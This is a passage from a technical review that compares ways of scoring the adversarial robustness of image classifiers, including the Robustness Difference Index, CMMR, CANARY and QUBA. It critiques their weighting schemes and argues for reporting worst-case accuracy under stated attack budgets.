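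Talluri tested a version of the Robustness Difference Index on ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and reports a Kendall's τ of 0.82 between its ranking and AutoAttack's. The listed values give 0.87, since the two measures order only three of the 45 pairs of networks differently. The index took about 12 seconds per network and AutoAttack about 360.

The agreement is good, but it is for a slightly different score. Talluri measures the distance between pairs of class centres, whereas the original formula, by Song and colleagues, uses the distance from each centre to the overall centre. In the earlier example, with class centres at 2 and 8 and an average distance of 1 within each class, the index is 0.83 by Talluri's formula and 0.67 by the original. Talluri also set the cut-offs for "high", "moderate" and "low" robustness on the same ten networks, and nobody has tested them on new ones.

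Two scores can also agree with each other but not with a third. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* derives two scores from the same matrix. On CIFAR-10, one ranked networks exactly as CLEVER did, while the other ranked them exactly as the Carlini–Wagner attack did.

Even the same attack can rank models differently at different budgets. *GREAT Score* (2023) compared AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 rankings at budgets of 0.3 and 0.7 and found a Spearman correlation (the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks) of 0.95. Because AutoAttack's own rankings change with the budget, no proxy can be expected to match them perfectly at every budget.

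The largest comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), covers different kinds of robustness. It tested 326 ImageNet networks and found no statistically significant rank correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions. Both scores were relative to clean accuracy, so they wouldn't agree simply because more accurate networks do better on both.

### Why agreement may not carry over

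All ten of Talluri's networks are convolutional networks trained on adversarial examples. Within such a group, class separation and robust accuracy may rise together because both improve with larger networks and more training data. A network with a different architecture could separate its classes just as well but have features that move much farther when a pixel changes, giving it a high index and low robust accuracy. Talluri acknowledges that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, need their own calibration. Song and colleagues included only one vision transformer, on a single dataset. The opposite signs that Dong and colleagues found for the GoogLeNet family support Talluri's caution.

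Gradient masking can also make the measures disagree. If an engineer puts Goodfellow's staircase function in front of a network, the features of clean images hardly change, so the index stays the same, but accuracy under PGD may jump. The PGD result then overstates the network's robustness, as would any proxy that still agreed with it.

Talluri's results suggest that the index is a poor detector of masking. The index alone detected 42% of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, while a combination of signals detected 92%. The 92% is probably optimistic, because Talluri chose one of the thresholds to reach that rate on the same set-ups. That threshold is also odd because it flags a network when the average gradient of the loss is large, so it would miss the CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was almost entirely zero. Of the ten networks, it flagged only the two least robust.

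A result in *Beyond Accuracy* deserves the same suspicion. Hesse and colleagues measured robustness with two attacks, FGSM and PGD. Networks trained for 600 passes with a modern recipe called A1, which uses no adversarial examples, kept 47% of their clean accuracy under these attacks. Comparable networks with ordinary training kept 12%, and a separate group of adversarially trained networks kept 52%. Hesse and colleagues suggest that longer training moves the decision boundary away from the images. Masked gradients could also explain the result, and FGSM and PGD can't rule them out. AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions overall, they report, but the result for one group could still be wrong.

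A related experiment ranked images instead of networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) recorded which of 500 images survived AutoAttack and compared the results between networks. The average τ was 0.82 across 16 healthy networks, 0.39 for a network whose training had collapsed, and 0.62 for one with altered logits. Much of the agreement among the healthy networks came from some images being harder to classify, since a ranking based only on difficulty, without an attack, reached 0.79. High agreement may therefore have little to do with attacks, and it can drop on broken networks, where evaluators most need a reliable score.

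### Combining scores into one number

When scores disagree, one option is to combine them. In *CMMR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind the 23 metrics, combine accuracy under attack with four measures of how much the attack changed the image. They note that the better of two defences depends on the test. With a budget of 0.03, TRADES beat a defence called Self Adaptive under FGSM but lost to it under an iterative attack. Under FGSM, Self Adaptive did better at budgets above about 0.09.

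CMMR sets its weights with the entropy method. For each score, the evaluator lists the values at m different budgets and divides each one by their sum, which gives shares fᵢ. Then

H = −(1 / ln m) Σᵢ fᵢ ln fᵢ

and the weight is proportional to 1 − H. A score that hardly changes has an H near 1 and gets almost no weight. With two budgets, suppose the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 for accuracy and 0.6 and 0.4 for structural similarity. H is 0.47 for accuracy and 0.97 for similarity, so accuracy gets about 95% of the weight.

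The method sounds objective because nobody picks the weights by hand. But here the weight depends on how steeply a score changes as the budget grows, which has no necessary connection with how well it distinguishes a robust network from a fragile one. CMMR's final weights were:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 0.49 |
| Structural similarity | 0.12 |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | 0.12 |
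| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.12 |
| Average ℓ2 distortion | 0.07 |
| Balancing term | 0.08 |

MSE is the average squared change to a pixel value. PSNR is a logarithm of the inverse of MSE, and the ℓ2 distortion of an image is a constant times the square root of its MSE. Three of the five measures are therefore the same quantity on different scales, and their combined weight is 0.31.

The direction of these measures is also hard to interpret. MSE rises and PSNR falls as an attack changes the image more. As with distortion, a large change suggests the network is robust only if the attack was designed to find the smallest change that would succeed.

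An invented example shows what such choices can do. Network A has a robust accuracy of 0.60 and a visibility score of 0.40, and network B has 0.45 and 0.50:

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, higher visibility counts as better | 0.500 | 0.475 | A |
| Visibility entered twice under different names | 0.467 | 0.483 | B |
| Entered twice, lower visibility counts as better | 0.600 | 0.483 | A |
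| Higher visibility better, with 80% of the weight | 0.440 | 0.490 | B |

Nothing about either network changes between the rows.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues support CMMR by showing that the combined score correlates with each of its components at 0.68 to 0.90. This evidence is nearly circular, because their method chooses the weights to maximise such correlations. They then average CMMR over four attacks, including FGSM, with equal weights, although they cite Carlini's objection to DEEPSEC's averages.

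In their experiment, the undefended version of Self Adaptive overtook the defended one at a budget of 0.13. They call the difference insignificant and point out that the undefended network was also more accurate under three of the attacks. That network needed a closer look because its clean accuracy was only 66.33%, compared with about 95% for the other two undefended networks. After an initial drop, its accuracy also hardly changed as the budget grew, which is one sign of a failing attack.

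A real pair of networks shows how a simpler formula can go wrong. Talluri proposes a "security score":

0.4 · clean accuracy + 0.4 · (1 − average attack success rate) + 0.2 · certified accuracy

On RobustBench, the small certified network has 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% certified accuracy. The undefended network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack, so its certified accuracy must also be 0%. If the attack success rate covers all images, the undefended network scores 0.379 and ranks above the certified network, which scores 0.374, even though the undefended network fails on every attacked image. If the success rate covers only images classified correctly before the attack, the certified network ranks higher, with 0.535 against 0.379.

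### Canary and QUBA

Sun, Chen and colleagues, in *CANARY*, take a more sophisticated approach. Their platform collects 26 metrics and submetrics, and they used it to test 15 ImageNet networks with 12 white-box and 12 black-box attacks. To merge the results they borrow item response theory from educational testing, where examiners estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of unequal difficulty. In a common version, a student of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

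1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. In Canary, the networks take the place of the students and the metrics that of the questions. The weights then come from the pattern of results, which is an improvement on choosing them by hand.

*CANARY* lists three assumptions behind estimating a model's "ability" from several metrics. All the metrics must measure one underlying trait, they must be independent once that trait is known, and the expected score must rise with the trait. Robustness metrics fit each assumption poorly. Resistance to attacks and resistance to corruptions did not correlate across the 326 networks of Hesse and colleagues. Confidence in the wrong class, confidence in the right class and the gap between them all come from the same output probabilities, so they remain related whatever the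 network's robustness. When several metrics are nearly identical, the estimated "ability" will tend to follow them. Finally, the undefended ImageNet network had a higher EBD than the PGD-trained one, although it had no accuracy left under PGD.

Using many metrics may add little separate information. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) measured 39 networks on robustness datasets and removed the part of each score that ordinary ImageNet accuracy could predict. Only one common pattern in the remainder could be distinguished from chance.

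Hesse and colleagues handle overlap more openly. Their QUBA score is a weighted mean of how many standard deviations a network is above or below the average on each of nine qualities. The three kinds of robustness each get a weight of one third, so together they count as much as accuracy. They avoid averaging ranks because a narrow lead and a huge one can both count as one place, and because adding new networks changes the ranks of old ones. For example, if A beats B on one measure and B beats A on another, their average ranks tie. If a network C is then added that comes last on the first measure and between them on the second, B has the better average rank.

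QUBA's fixed averages avoid this, and its ranking was stable when Hesse and colleagues recalculated the averages from random subsets of 100 networks. But its weights may not be right for every user. Robustness to attacks makes up only one eighteenth of the score, and the overall winner, EVA02-B/14, was the least robust to attacks of the top five. The weights may suit someone who wants a good general-purpose network, but anyone expecting attacks should change them, as Hesse and colleagues intend users to do.

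### Many measures or one worst case?

Liu and colleagues argue for many measures because a network can do well on one and badly on another. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks may be weak against attacks in other norms or against corruptions, and accuracy does not measure confidence. They also propose different uses for their metrics, such as comparing defences with the scores for clean outputs and guiding changes to a network's structure with the neuron scores. *Complexity Matters* (2024) supports the case for many measures, citing a 2023 comparison by Kim and colleagues in which boundary thickness, flatness of the loss and local Lipschitz estimates each captured only part of robustness.

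In Liu and colleagues' journal tables, AWP scores higher than TRADES on both accuracy under attack and EBD. This weakens one of their main examples of why accuracy alone would mislead, which is that TRADES has the highest accuracy under attack but not the largest EBD. The example fits the networks in their 2021 preprint better.

The argument for one worst-case figure starts from the attacker, who does not have to accept an average. The same tables show how much this can matter:

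| Network | ℓ1 PGD | ℓ2 PGD | ℓ∞ PGD | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 71.7% | 52.3% | 35.1% | 53.0% | 35.1% |
| TRADES | 66.8% | 50.1% | 36.7% | 51.2% | 36.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 68.0% | 50.9% | 39.8% | 52.9% | 39.8% |
| AWP | 75.8% | 63.5% | 55.5% | 64.9% | 55.5% |

PGD training ranks second by average accuracy and last by lowest accuracy. Talluri also found a large difference on newer networks, where accuracy was 11.2 points lower under the worst norm than on average. Talluri's abstract gives this gap as 23.5 points, the figure mentioned earlier, but in the experiment that was the drop from the ℓ∞ test to the worst norm. Even the worst-norm result probably overstates robustness, because it is the lowest accuracy under any single norm. An attacker who could choose the norm separately for each image would do at least as much damage and probably more.

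Taking the worst case across norms still implicitly weights them, because the result depends on the budget chosen for each norm. In the table, ℓ∞ is the worst norm for every network partly because its budget allows much larger changes than the ℓ2 budget. With a small enough ℓ∞ budget, ℓ2 would become the worst norm and PGD training would rank second again.

Worst-case accuracy is the better basis for choosing a network that will face attackers, provided that the evaluator states the attack budgets and reports each threat model separately. Confidence, coverage and boundary distance can help to explain the result or expose a faulty attack. If they were added to robust accuracy, good scores on properties that don't matter to an attacker could offset failures under attack.
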